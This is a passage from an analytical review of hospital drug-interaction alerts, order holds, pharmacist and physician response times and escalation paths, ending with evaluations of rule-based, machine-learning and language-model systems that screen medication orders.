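The same group tested a milder interruption at the university's hospitals. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues studied alerts for warfarin combined with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), common painkillers such as ibuprofen that also raise the risk of bleeding. One group of clinicians saw a customised alert that required a response, while the other saw the commercial software's passive alert. According to the registry copy on DecenTrialz, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the customised version was meant to make clinicians pause and enter a specific reason before overriding it.

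The customised alert did no better than the passive one (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The interval is too wide to show that the alerts were equivalent, but there was no sign of an effect close to that of the block.

The likely explanation is that the near-hard stop took more effort to override than an alert that only required a reason. Typing a reason takes a few seconds, and any reason will do. Prescribers in Alabama gave meaningless reasons for overriding allergy alerts, and if clinicians in Philadelphia did the same, the extra step would have recorded their decisions without changing them. For most indications, a clinician could get past the near-hard stop only by phoning a pharmacist, who could object, and justifying the order.

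The two Philadelphia trials don't isolate the effect of a stronger alert. They involved different drugs, and doctors may have been more willing to give up an antibiotic that has substitutes than a painkiller. One comparison group also had a pharmacist's call, while the other had a passive alert. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to either a block or an alert that requires a reason, for the same drug pair.

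In these trials, the milder alert had no detectable benefit, and the block changed prescribing but also stopped some drugs that patients needed. These results give little support to hospitals that hope requiring a reason will be a safe compromise.

### Removing low-value alerts in Dutch intensive care

Dutch researchers tried to make alerts more effective by showing fewer of them. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial in nine intensive care units, which had 156 beds in total and admitted about 11,200 patients a year.

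The screening software used the G-Standaard, a national drug database that most Dutch hospitals rely on. The database was originally written for outpatients. Intensive care patients often have failing kidneys or livers and take many drugs, which makes them more vulnerable. But staff monitor them continuously and can therefore manage some drug combinations that would be unsafe at home.

The researchers first drew up a list of interactions that matter in intensive care. They selected candidates from the database by severity and by how often they occurred in these units. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists then rated them, first in an online questionnaire and then at a meeting. An interaction stayed on the list if doctors should always avoid it or if it required monitoring beyond what the unit did routinely. The panel rejected about 40% of the interactions it assessed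 (Bakker, 2023, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*).

The software then stopped showing alerts for the rejected interactions. It didn't block any orders. Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts, so they saw fewer than before. The other four had none before the trial and received only the selected ones.

#### A trial in steps

The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All nine units began under their old arrangements, and each month one more unit switched to the selected alerts, in random order, until all nine had switched. The researchers could compare units that had switched with those still waiting, and each unit with its own earlier results.

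Bakker and colleagues chose this design because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from doctors who were used to them. The design also avoids a weakness of the Philadelphia trial, in which doctors who worked side by side could be in different groups. In the Dutch trial, everyone in a unit saw the same alerts at any given time.

The new system is always more common later in the trial, so if prescribing was improving anyway, some of that improvement could look like an effect of the alerts. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but with only nine units the problem is hard to rule out.

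#### What changed

The trial included 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. The main outcome was the number of high-risk combinations that patients received per 1,000 drug administrations.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,353 | 5,534 |
| High-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations | 35.6 | 26.2 |

The raw difference was 26%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from something other than the alerts. An uncontrolled before-and-after study, like most of those from Chinese hospitals, could easily have reported the larger figure.

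A 12% fall is also smaller than the 20% the researchers had planned for. At the starting rate, it means about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations.

Bakker also reports that units monitored patients better and that intensive care stays became shorter. The alerts could plausibly have improved monitoring directly, since those that remained concerned interactions that need extra tests. The shorter stays are harder to attribute to the alerts, because length of stay also depends on staffing, free beds and how ill patients are, all of which can change over a year. A modest fall in interactions also seems a small cause for noticeably shorter stays.

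The result doesn't show that removing alerts caused the improvement. In four units the intervention added alerts where there had been none, so the 12% combines the effects of adding and removing alerts. Every unit also received training and two reports comparing its interactions with those of the other units. Doctors who learned that their unit gave risky combinations more often than others might have prescribed more carefully regardless of the alerts.

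Still, this is the best evidence that a hospital can reduce dangerous prescribing while showing doctors fewer interactions. Doctors could always proceed with an order, so a patient couldn't end up without a drug because someone forgot to make a phone call.

### Other trials of interaction alerts

Trials in other settings have had mixed results. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support in primary care* compared automatic alerts that doctors could customise with checks that doctors had to request. Automatic alerts reduced duplicate treatments (odds ratio 0.55), but prescribing problems overall were equally common in both groups.

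Doctors in the automatic group ignored 585 alerts. For about three-quarters of these, they said that the benefit outweighed the risk, that they already knew about the interaction, or that it wasn't important.

More recent trials have focused on newer anticoagulants such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot that ran from August 2022 to April 2023 in a large American health system. Alerts appeared when a prescription conflicted with the drug's label, given the patient's kidney function, the reason for treatment or an interacting drug. Incomplete data caused 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6%) to be false. Two scenarios also had errors in the alert's design or implementation, which staff quickly found and fixed. If the software had been holding orders instead of showing alerts, each of these mistakes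 would have kept an anticoagulant from a patient until someone noticed.

*Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, a trial protocol, describes a design closer to escalation. The researchers planned to randomly assign prescribers to different alerts, including ones that bring in pharmacists from anticoagulation clinics. They also wanted the system to keep monitoring patients after the first prescription. This would address the weakness Strom identified, because a pharmacist could follow up even if the prescriber got distracted.

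*Shifting patterns in clinical pharmacy interventions* (Santos, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) was not randomised, but its workload figures are useful. It compared periods before and after a hospital in São Paulo connected interaction-checking software to its ordering system. Pharmacists intervened in 11.2% of hospital stays before the change and 13.4% afterwards. The increase could mean that pharmacists caught more real problems or simply that the software gave them more to review. The researchers call the software artificial intelligence, but it applies fixed rules, so the study provides no evidence about learned models.

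Randomised trials have found benefits from alerts less often than other studies have. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 8 of 13 randomised trials (62%) found better prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs (89%). Counting positive studies is a crude comparison because the alerts and settings differed. But this gap would be expected if the results of some before-and-after studies included improvements that the alerts did not cause, as the raw Dutch figures did.

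### Bleeding, late doses and reviewers' time

Of the 13 randomised trials in that review, 10 did not report patient outcomes, so they can't show whether a hold makes patients safer overall. The other three include the Dutch trial, where stays were shorter, and the Philadelphia trial, where there were delays.

One practical reason to measure prescribing instead of bleeding is that a trial measuring bleeding could take years. The earlier worked example assumed that 2% of patients would be harmed without a hold and that a hold would prevent half of those cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 held orders and as many comparable orders that were not held. At the rate the block fired in Philadelphia, two hospitals would need about six years to collect them, even if every order were for a different patient.

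As a rough estimate under the same assumptions, holding 100 orders would prevent one case of harm. The Philadelphia trial had about two important delays per 100 alerts, so the block would be worthwhile only if a delay were less than half as bad as the harm it prevented. The true balance is probably less favourable to the block, because pharmacists' calls already prevent some of the bleeding.

A trial could use abnormal INR results as an outcome, since they are more common than bleeding. It would need to count low results as well as high ones, because a low INR could mean that a patient's warfarin had been stopped by accident. The INR wouldn't detect a missed antibiotic, so the researchers would also have to compare the time each drug was due with the time a nurse gave it.

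Trials need to measure reviewers' time separately. The near-hard stop shifted the work of starting the call from pharmacists to prescribers, but the trial's main outcome doesn't show how many calls followed or how long they took. The Dutch protocol planned to record how often doctors overrode alerts, which doesn't measure how long a doctor or pharmacist spends on each one.

The most useful change would be to measure how long it took until the patient received the original drug or a suitable substitute, or until a clinician recorded a decision to give neither, rather than whether the doctor reordered the drug within 10 minutes. This would distinguish doctors who switched antibiotics, which would count as a success, from those who forgot to phone the pharmacist.

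## How long review and escalation take

A held order can be delayed at several steps before the patient gets a drug. A pharmacist has to notice it, the prescriber may have to answer a question, someone has to release or change the order, and a nurse has to give the dose. Researchers have mostly timed these steps separately. The typical wait at each step is short, but the slow cases matter more for a review deadline because those are the holds that reach it.

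### From order to verification

At UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, pharmacists used to review emergency department antibiotics only when a nurse phoned or sent a request form. In January 2022 the hospital rearranged their work list so that urgent antibiotic orders stood out without a request. According to *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, the median time to verify an intravenous antibiotic fell from 21 minutes to 7. The slowest quarter of orders took at least 13 minutes, down from at least 45. Most of the original wait was likely time before any pharmacist knew about the order, since the reviews themselves probably didn't get much faster. Two other emergency departments had medians of 3 to 5 minutes. Pittsburgh may have been slower because it had no pharmacist working in the department.

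Orders that trigger an alert can take much longer to resolve. Watkins, Aguero and Jaecks (2018), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Time to Order Resolution*, studied 138 antibiotic orders with an allergy alert at a Philadelphia hospital. The median time until a pharmacist approved or discontinued the order was 12 minutes if the record described the patient's reaction or showed that the patient had tolerated a similar drug, and 33 minutes if it did neither. When those details were missing and the pharmacist documented a query, the median was 93 minutes.

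The 93-minute figure is imprecise because it comes from only 14 orders. But it is probably the closest match to an AI hold, because in those orders software had raised an objection and the pharmacist lacked the fact needed to settle it. When the details were on record, even orders that led to a query took a median of 11 minutes.

Missing details may also cause longer delays in the evening. They added 21 minutes to the median on the day shift and 50 minutes between 15:00 and 23:00, although the evening estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Watkins and colleagues point out that many prescribers leave at about 17:00, so pharmacists have fewer people to ask. The 10 p.m. warfarin order would fall in the evening shift.

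Orders marked urgent can still be delayed, and may arrive only slightly sooner than routine ones. *Evaluation of STAT medication ordering process in a community hospital* (Abdelaziz, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) timed urgent orders at a New Jersey hospital whose policy allowed 30 minutes from order to dose. The median was 29 minutes, but 26% took more than an hour. *Reducing Time to Antibiotic Delivery in Pediatric Patients with Suspected Sepsis* reports that on the Pittsburgh hospital's wards, antibiotics for suspected sepsis arrived after a median of 42.5 minutes when marked urgent and 51 minutes when routine.

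Pharmacist verification doesn't seem to have caused the delays in New Jersey. Pharmacist-verified orders took a median of 27 minutes, while orders that physicians entered directly, without verification, took 34. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that nurses, who helped enter the verified orders, knew about them sooner.

### Nine minutes for a patient's record

A proper review takes longer when the pharmacist has to read more of the record. Lazaryan, Abu-Kishk and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness*, timed an experienced pharmacist who reviewed the drugs of children in a seven-bed intensive care unit in Israel without visiting the unit. Nurses faxed a drug list each morning, and the pharmacist could open the medical record from the pharmacy. The pharmacist checked indications, contraindications, doses, routes, duplicates and interactions,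 and recorded the findings on a form with references.

Reviewing one record took 8.9 minutes, plus 0.8 minutes for each additional drug. The 8.9 minutes appears to be a statistical model's baseline rather than the average, because the median first review took 13 minutes. Only about a quarter of reviews took 10 minutes or less.

Shanghai's 30-second timed-release limit is about an eighteenth of 8.9 minutes. A question about one interaction needs less reading than a full review. But if the answer depends on the patient's record, such a short limit is reasonable only when the software already shows the deciding facts beside the order. For the warfarin order, those facts are the latest INR, any change to the warfarin dose, and the infection the antibiotic is for.

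At 8.9 minutes per hold, a pharmacist would review fewer than seven holds an hour, compared with the 20 assumed in the earlier queue example.

### Getting an answer from a physician

Pharmacists often get no answer. In the Israeli unit, senior physicians didn't comment on 31 of the pharmacist's 84 recommendations. The share was higher for recommendations about drug interactions, at 13 of 29.

In a much larger study, *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital*, Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues (2016) analysed 34,506 messages that pharmacists attached to prescriptions at an English teaching hospital in 2012. Staff signed off 46.6% of them. Of the 9,991 messages that asked for a change the researchers could check, 35.8% led to that change, and only about one in five did so within 24 hours.

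This is partly because the software addressed the messages to no particular person, and a physician saw only a small icon the next time they opened the patient's prescriptions. Pharmacists probably phoned about anything urgent, so these delays overstate how long an urgent query would take. Still, physicians were slightly less likely to act on messages about high-risk medicines than on others, which suggests that a drug's higher risk didn't make up for the messages being easy to miss.

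Messages that alert a named person get much faster replies. *Characterizing the Patterns of Electronic Health Record–Integrated Secure Messaging Use* (2023) covers 9.6 million messages at 14 American hospitals and their clinics. Among conversations that received a reply, the median reply time was 2.4 minutes, and a quarter took 15 minutes or longer. Hospital pharmacists replied fastest, with a median of 1.4 minutes. These figures exclude unanswered messages, which escalation paths are meant to catch.

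The median conversation lasted 25 minutes, about ten times the median time to first reply, and a quarter lasted nearly four hours or more. Some of those conversations may have moved on to other matters, but a hospital that measured only the time to first reply would underestimate how long its staff take to settle questions.

Quick replies also require clinicians to accept constant interruption. At one academic hospital, daytime hospital physicians and other practitioners handled an average of 130 messages each per day, and the median message was read within 39 seconds (*Volume and Patterns of Electronic Messaging Use Among Hospitalists*). A notice about a held order sent through the same channel would compete with those messages for attention.

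Phoning takes more of the pharmacist's time, but a question asked by phone is harder to overlook. *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists’ Clarification Calls* reports that a call to clarify a prescription took a mean of 9.1 minutes in four community pharmacies in Newfoundland. Irish community pharmacists seem to prefer the phone for urgent matters. In *Community pharmacists’ views on the implementation of a national electronic prescription transfer*, 60.4% considered electronic messages appropriate for clinical issues such as interactions, but only 20.6% did when the matter was urgent.

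| Wait | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency antibiotic to verification, Pittsburgh, before the change | 21 minutes | 45 minutes |
| The same, after the change | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Antibiotic with an allergy alert, details missing and prescriber queried, Philadelphia | 93 minutes | Not given |
| Urgent order to dose, New Jersey | 29 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Secure message to first reply, answered messages only | 2.4 minutes | 15 minutes |
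| Secure message to end of conversation | 25 minutes | 235 minutes |

A hospital shouldn't set a deadline by adding up the medians. If an order has to pass through three independent waits, and each has a 75% chance of being quick, all three will be quick only 42% of the time.

### A trial of automatic paging

The best-known trial of automatic paging, *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation* (Kuperman, Teich and colleagues, 1999), tested software that checked hospital patients' laboratory results and drug records for 12 dangerous conditions. The software paged the covering physician for patients in the intervention group. It sent no pages for the control group, though the laboratory still phoned about results that met its usual criteria.

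The researchers read the charts of 192 cases to find out when a physician ordered appropriate treatment. The median time was 1.0 hour with automatic paging and 1.6 hours without it, a reduction of 38%. But the mean was 4.1 hours with paging and 4.6 hours without it, because some patients in both groups waited many hours, even when the page arrived at once.

The dangerous condition also resolved sooner with paging, after a median of 8.4 hours instead of 8.9, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of adverse events didn't differ significantly between the groups. The trial had fewer than 100 cases in each group, so it could have missed a worthwhile reduction in harm.

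A later randomised trial on general medicine wards compared automatic pages with phone calls from the laboratory for 165 critical results. The median response time was 16 minutes with pages and 39.5 minutes with calls, but the difference was not statistically significant. The slowest quarter of responses took at least 141 minutes with pages and 104.5 minutes with calls, so paging may have sped up the typical response but not the slowest ones.

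These trials support sending a hold directly to the physician covering the patient. But even the median time in Kuperman and colleagues' intervention group was an hour, so the trials don't show that a page makes a short review deadline safe. Two differences also limit how far that group's result applies to drug holds. First, a physician who receives a dangerous potassium result can usually order treatment alone, whereas lifting a hold may also require a pharmacist. Second, the benefit in the trial was larger for results that the laboratory wouldn't have phoned about, and a held order is already on a pharmacist's list, so an automatic page would add less new information.

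### When nobody acknowledges the message

Some laboratory systems escalate automatically if the first physician doesn't respond. Parl's *Crisis values* describes one that sends critical results to clinicians' pagers and escalates the alert if they don't acknowledge it. The median time to acknowledgement was under three minutes, but Parl helped develop the system, and the figure measures how long physicians took to confirm receipt, not to treat the patient. A systematic review by Liebow, Derzon and colleagues also covers systems that switch to notifying staff manually if nobody acknowledges an automatic alert.

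Making alerts more visible can greatly shorten response times when staff would otherwise have to look for them. *A Service-Oriented Healthcare Message Alerting Architecture in an Asia Medical Center* describes an early American system for laboratory alerts. At first, average response times ranged from 5.1 to 58.2 hours across nursing divisions. The average dropped to 3.6 hours when staff saw the alerts while reviewing laboratory results, and to about six minutes after the hospital installed a flashing light.

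Sending a message to more people can make a response less likely. Patient Safety Solutions cites a 2009 study by Singh in which sending a test report to two physicians doubled the risk that nobody followed it up. Each physician may have assumed that the other would act. An escalation path can call several people, but one named person should remain responsible for the order.

Faster messages don't necessarily reduce harm. One hospital replaced manual reporting of critical clotting results with automatic texts to physicians' phones, but the rate of major bleeding did not change significantly in a retrospective comparison of patients on warfarin (*Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes*).

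### What delay costs in septic shock

Septic shock is the clearest example of a condition whose treatment can't wait for a long review. Guidelines for children recommend giving antibiotics within one hour of recognising septic shock, and within three hours if sepsis has damaged organs without causing shock, according to *Improving Antimicrobial Delivery for Pediatric Patients in ED* (Butler, Nissen and colleagues, 2024). Guidelines for adults also set a one-hour limit for septic shock.

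Among patients with septic shock, each additional hour before the first antibiotic is associated with roughly 7% higher odds of death. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, an hour's delay would raise that to about 31.4%, or one more death per 70 patients. In the earlier worked example, reviewing a held order spared one patient in 100 from harm. Holding the first antibiotic for an hour in septic shock could therefore do more harm than the drug interaction.

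The 7% comes from observational data, so the delay may not explain all of it. Patients with unclear symptoms wait longer and may differ in other ways, while the sickest patients may get antibiotics first. The studies also measured delays in hours, so they don't show the exact effect of a delay of minutes. If the effect were proportional, a 15-minute hold would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of death.

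A hospital in Saudi Arabia had a procedure much like a hold. The pharmacy wouldn't dispense certain antibiotics until the on-call infectious disease consultant confirmed approval by phone or in person. *Implementing a Collaborative Sepsis Protocol on the Time to Antibiotics* reports that patients received antibiotics a mean of 140 minutes after meeting the criteria for severe sepsis. The approval requirement was one cause of the delay. Staff also found slow order processing, slow delivery through the hospital's tube system, and little sense of urgency in the emergency department.

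#### Whether verification delays the first dose

Ordinary pharmacist verification seems to delay first doses only slightly, if at all. In Pittsburgh, when the share of emergency antibiotic orders verified before the dose rose from 63% to 93%, the median time to the first intravenous dose went from 50 to 51 minutes. Nurses could still take vials from the cabinet in urgent cases, which probably protected the patients who couldn't wait.

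*Impact of Autoverification Strategies on Time to Antimicrobial Administration* (Vo, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared orders that software approved automatically with orders that a pharmacist had to verify. Patients received 68.7% of the automatically approved drugs within an hour and 58% of the others. The researchers concluded that there was no difference because the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). But with only 150 orders in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 21 percentage points. Pharmacists intervened 20 times per 100 orders when they had to verify them, and 1.33 times per 100 when they did not.

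Those interventions could save time overall if they correct an ineffective prescription. *Impact of prospective verification of intravenous antibiotics in an ed* (2016) measured the time until patients received an appropriate antibiotic, not just any antibiotic. The mean fell from 15.2 to 8.1 hours after pharmacists began reviewing orders in advance. Each period included only 64 patients, most of whom were not critically ill, and other changes could have contributed to the drop.

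A short hold may not delay the dose if the pharmacy prepares the drug while the pharmacist waits for an answer. In Pittsburgh, the pharmacy delivered an antibiotic a median of 27 minutes after the order, and the first dose followed at about 51 minutes. Review and preparation can't overlap if the software blocks preparation as soon as it detects an interaction.

For septic shock, even that may leave too little time. By the Pittsburgh medians, the patient gets the dose about 44 minutes after verification, which leaves about 15 minutes of the one-hour limit for review. The hospital would do better to release the drug and alert the pharmacist and physician at once, unless the combination is so dangerous that the patient needs a different antibiotic.

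### An escalation path, step by step

Most held orders allow more time for review than orders for septic shock do. Suppose the woman on warfarin needs her first antibiotic dose within three hours, and the software holds the order at 22:10. A hospital could use the following steps, but would need to adjust the example times to fit its own response times.

| Time | Person called | What triggers the call | Who is responsible for the order |
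|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Verifying pharmacist | The software places the hold | Verifying pharmacist |
| 22:20 | Prescriber | The pharmacist has a question or hasn't opened the hold | Verifying pharmacist, or a backup pharmacist if the first is silent |
| 22:30 | Covering physician | The prescriber hasn't made a decision | The same pharmacist |
| 22:45 | Senior physician | Still no decision, or the physician and pharmacist disagree | The senior physician after accepting the case; the pharmacist until then |
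| 23:10 | Nobody new | The review deadline passes | The senior physician if they accepted; otherwise the pharmacist |

The verifying pharmacist needs enough information to decide without opening several screens. The message should list both drugs and their doses, the reason for the antibiotic, the latest INR with its date, the patient's allergies and kidney function, and the time the first dose is due. It should also state what will happen at 23:10. The countdown should continue after the pharmacist opens the message, since that only shows they have seen it, and stop when they release the order, reject it with a replacement in place, or ask the prescriber a question.

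If the pharmacist doesn't open the hold within ten minutes, the software should call a backup pharmacist as well as the prescriber. The prescriber can choose another antibiotic but may not have the authority to release the held order.

The prescriber should receive a question they can answer in one reply. "Interaction with warfarin, please review" leaves the prescriber to work out the options. A better message would give the INR and the pharmacist's direct number, suggest a specific alternative antibiotic, and ask whether to switch to it or continue the current one with a lower warfarin dose and a blood test on a stated date. A reply of "OK" doesn't resolve the hold, because the pharmacist can't tell which option the prescriber accepted, and someone still has to change the order.

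The pharmacist should stay responsible while waiting for the prescriber to respond. In the Philadelphia warfarin trial, patients went without drugs after orders were blocked and the prescriber was expected to call. If the prescriber says "I'll look at it in five minutes," the software can postpone the next call by five minutes but shouldn't cancel it.

The covering physician may never have met the patient, so the message has to add what the prescriber already knew, including the diagnosis, how ill the patient is, why the prescriber chose this antibiotic, and which treatments have failed. It should also say who has already been called and when. The covering physician may reasonably want to examine the patient before deciding. If so, the pharmacist needs to know when to expect a decision, and the physician needs to know how long the dose can wait.

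The senior physician settles disagreements or steps in for colleagues who haven't answered. The message asking for their help should set out what the pharmacist and the physician each recommend, and the likely harm from the interaction and from waiting. A senior physician who accepts the case becomes responsible for the decision, but the pharmacist still has to check that it is entered in the order, because spoken approval doesn't unlock the drug cabinet.

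At 23:10 the hospital applies the default it chose in advance. If the law and the balance of risks allow the order to be released at that point, the pharmacy releases the antibiotic with an INR test already booked. If the order has to stay blocked, the calls continue, and the nurse should know that the patient still has no antibiotic.

The English messages show why the software shouldn't treat a sign-off as a decision. Pharmacists did 39.3% of the sign-offs themselves, sometimes just to clear the icon after a change. Physicians were less likely to sign off messages from the most senior pharmacists than messages from junior ones, but more likely to do what the senior pharmacists asked.

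Calling people one at a time delays the response when each one passes the problem upward. At a cancer hospital in northern India, nurses reported abnormal vital signs to a junior doctor, who examined the patient before calling the emergency team. *Evaluation of Automated Alert and Activation of Medical Emergency Team* found that automatic calls to the team shortened the delay by skipping those steps. For an urgent drug, a hospital could call the pharmacist and the covering physician at the same time, with the pharmacist responsible for the order.

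### Nights, handovers and failed messages

An escalation path written for weekday staffing may not work at night. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, only one of 100 hospitals had a pharmacy open around the clock. The others opened for a median of 9 hours on weekdays, 5 on Saturdays and 3 on Sundays. Outside those hours, 90 of the 100 hospitals relied on an off-site pharmacist on call. The survey dates from before 2015, so opening hours may have changed.

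An on-site pharmacist may still be busy. *Review of Adult Critical Care Calls to the Out-of-Hours Resident Pharmacist Service* counted 5,085 calls from intensive care units in the evening and at night. Nearly all were requests to supply a drug, and 92.9% took 50 minutes or more to complete. The pharmacist may have done other work during that time, but a hospital can't assume that an on-site pharmacist will answer a hold within ten minutes.

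*Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based system at the Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai, with built-in messaging between doctors and pharmacists. Ward pharmacists answer queries from 08:00 to 17:30, and an on-call pharmacist answers them from 17:30 to 08:00. Doctors can send pictures and files or phone the clinical pharmacy department at any hour.

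The system shows the doctor mild warnings but lets the order through. For a severe interaction, the doctor must enter a reason and a pharmacist must approve the order. If an interaction could be life-threatening, the software blocks the order until the doctor changes it. The software checks an order in about 0.08 seconds, so almost all of the wait for a severe interaction comes from the doctor and pharmacist. When a pharmacist refuses an order, they send it back with a reason and the system cancels it immediately. The doctor then has to write a new one, and a child could go without treatment if the doctor is distracted. A timer that runs until the child has a replacement order would reduce that risk.

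Handover creates a similar gap, because the person who knows about the hold goes home. *Prevalence, risk factors, and outcomes associated with delayed second doses of antibiotics* suggests how easily this happens. It found that about one in four sepsis patients at an American academic hospital received their second dose late, and that delays were more likely if the patient had left the emergency department before the dose was due. To prevent this with holds, the outgoing pharmacist should remain responsible for each open order until a named colleague accepts it. The deadline should not restart at the change of shift, since the patient has been waiting the whole time.

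Wrong contact details waste time because the sender can't tell whether the details are wrong or the reply is slow. *Push notifications for critical labs results* reports that staff delivered most critical results within 10 minutes. Laboratory technicians often attributed the slower cases to calling the wrong clinician or not getting a call back. Software should look up who is on duty each time it sends a message, rather than use the name on the original order. If a message can't be delivered, or the recipient replies that they are off duty, the software should make the next call immediately.

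If the messaging system fails, every escalation step can fail at once, because messages to all four people may go through the same server. The pharmacy's screen should show when messages stop going out, and staff need a printed list of phone numbers that someone checks regularly. The ward also needs a way to get emergency drugs from the cabinet if the software that placed the hold stops running and can't release it.

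## Tests of AI systems that screen drug orders

Pharmacists could answer holds sooner if software took over some routine verification, because they would have more time to review the held orders. Researchers have tested fixed rules, machine-learning models and language models for this work, but mostly on past orders or written cases, and the tests include few drug interactions.

### Rules that pass routine orders

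*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* (Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-day test of automatic verification in April 2022 at the hospitals of the Mayo Clinic, an American health system. The researchers chose ten of the drugs that pharmacists there verified most often. Most were low-risk, such as laxatives and the painkiller acetaminophen, but the team added some riskier ones to test the system's limits. For each drug, pharmacists agreed on the conditions an order had to meet to need no human review, covering dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions.

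The rules ran in the background while pharmacists verified the same orders without seeing the software's results. Of 13,404 orders, pharmacists verified 13,133 as written, and the software would have passed 7,388 of those. The other 271 were rejected or changed by a pharmacist, or cancelled first. The software would have passed 105 of these.

| Drug | Orders | Passed by the software | Passed, but did not go through as written |
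|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone (reverses opioids) | 1,288 | 83% | 1 |
| Ondansetron (for nausea) | 1,896 | 51% | 8 |
| Acetaminophen | 2,744 | 50% | 50 |
| Potassium chloride | 1,891 | 29% | 1 |
| Haloperidol (an antipsychotic) | 484 | 19% | 2 |
| All ten drugs | 13,404 | 56% | 105 |

Most of the 105 were matters of convenience. The largest group, 51 orders, had schedule changes, such as moving a stomach drug to before meals. In 19 cases, the software spotted a pair of duplicate orders but kept the one the pharmacist removed. In nine orders, the only change was which cabinet would supply the drug.

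The five orders that involved a laboratory or test value are the most relevant to drug interactions. In most of them, the pharmacist seemed to have relied on a QTc result that was over a week old or not yet final. The rule for ondansetron used only results from the previous seven days, so a pharmacist who remembers last month's abnormal heart tracing can catch something the rule misses, although the old tracing may be out of date.

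The team found no significant safety concerns among the 105 orders. But they treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so an order counted as a success even if the pharmacist and the software both missed a problem. Pharmacists approved a quarter of the orders in four seconds or less.

The software was much worse at picking out bad orders than at passing good ones. Of the 5,911 orders it failed, only 166 (2.8%) did not go through as written, compared with 1.4% of the orders it passed. Ojha and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 98.6%, but they count a pass as the positive result. If every failed order triggered an alert, the alerts' positive predictive value would be 2.8%, far below the 16% at Erlangen. Failed orders should therefore go to ordinary verification, and only a separate, stricter rule should place a hold.

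#### How much time this frees

Automatic passing would free an estimated 28.7 pharmacist hours a week across the Mayo hospitals, enough for about 190 record reviews at the Israeli pharmacist's pace of 8.9 minutes each. But the median order took only ten seconds to verify, so the time would be saved in short intervals across hospitals in several states. The estimate also excludes the work of keeping the rules up to date, which the team considered the biggest challenge.

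An earlier observational study, *The impact of drug order complexity on prospective medication order review* (Dakwa, Marshall and Chaffee, 2019), had similarly modest results. According to Ojha and colleagues, it could not establish that more complex orders take longer to verify. Dropping the simplest orders from review would have saved 4.1 to 7.6 seconds per order.

If routine orders and holds share one list, taking the routine orders off it may help more by shortening the queue than by saving hours. A hospital could instead keep the routine orders on the list and show holds first, without losing any checks.

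The choice of drugs for automatic release matters a great deal, and laxatives are much better candidates than antibiotics. In the American comparison of automatically approved antimicrobials, pharmacists intervened 20 times per 100 orders they had to verify. At the Mayo Clinic, only 2 in 100 orders for the ten drugs did not go through as written.

### How a learned model flags unusual orders

A learned model can estimate how common an order is for similar patients. If nearly everyone on a ward takes 5 mg of a drug and an order arrives for 50 mg, the model gives it a low probability and flags it, even if nobody has set a dose limit. Developers can also train a model on past orders that pharmacists changed, to score how closely a new order resembles them.

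*Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data* (Balestra, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts which orders will need a pharmacist's intervention. The model uses prescribers' actions in the ordering system and other contextual details, but not the patient's medical record. In principle, it could catch mistakes that no interaction database lists. But it couldn't identify the problem as, for example, an interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic, so the pharmacist would have to search the chart to find out why the order was on hold.

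HealthExec reports that the team used two weeks of data from an academic medical centre and that the model's area under the curve was 0.91. This means that, given a random order that needed an intervention and a random one that didn't, the model scores the first higher 91% of the time. The test used data from the same hospital, so accuracy elsewhere could be lower.

An area of 0.91 sounds excellent but is compatible with many false alarms. For example, a model with that score might catch 80% of problem orders while wrongly flagging 15% of the others. If 2% of orders have a problem, as at the Mayo Clinic, then of every 1,000 orders:

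- 20 have a problem, and the model flags 16 of them.
- 980 have no problem, and the model flags 147 of them.

The pharmacist would receive 163 flags, and about 10% of them would be real problems. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more problems. A hospital therefore needs to know how many alerts and misses to expect at the cut-off it plans to use, which the area under the curve doesn't show.

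### How a language model reads the record

A language model receives the patient's record as text, along with instructions called a prompt. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), software first wrote out each patient's events, test results and prescriptions in date order. The prompt contained instructions to find safety problems that needed action. For each patient, the model generated a yes-or-no verdict, a probability, a list of problems with supporting evidence, and a proposed intervention.

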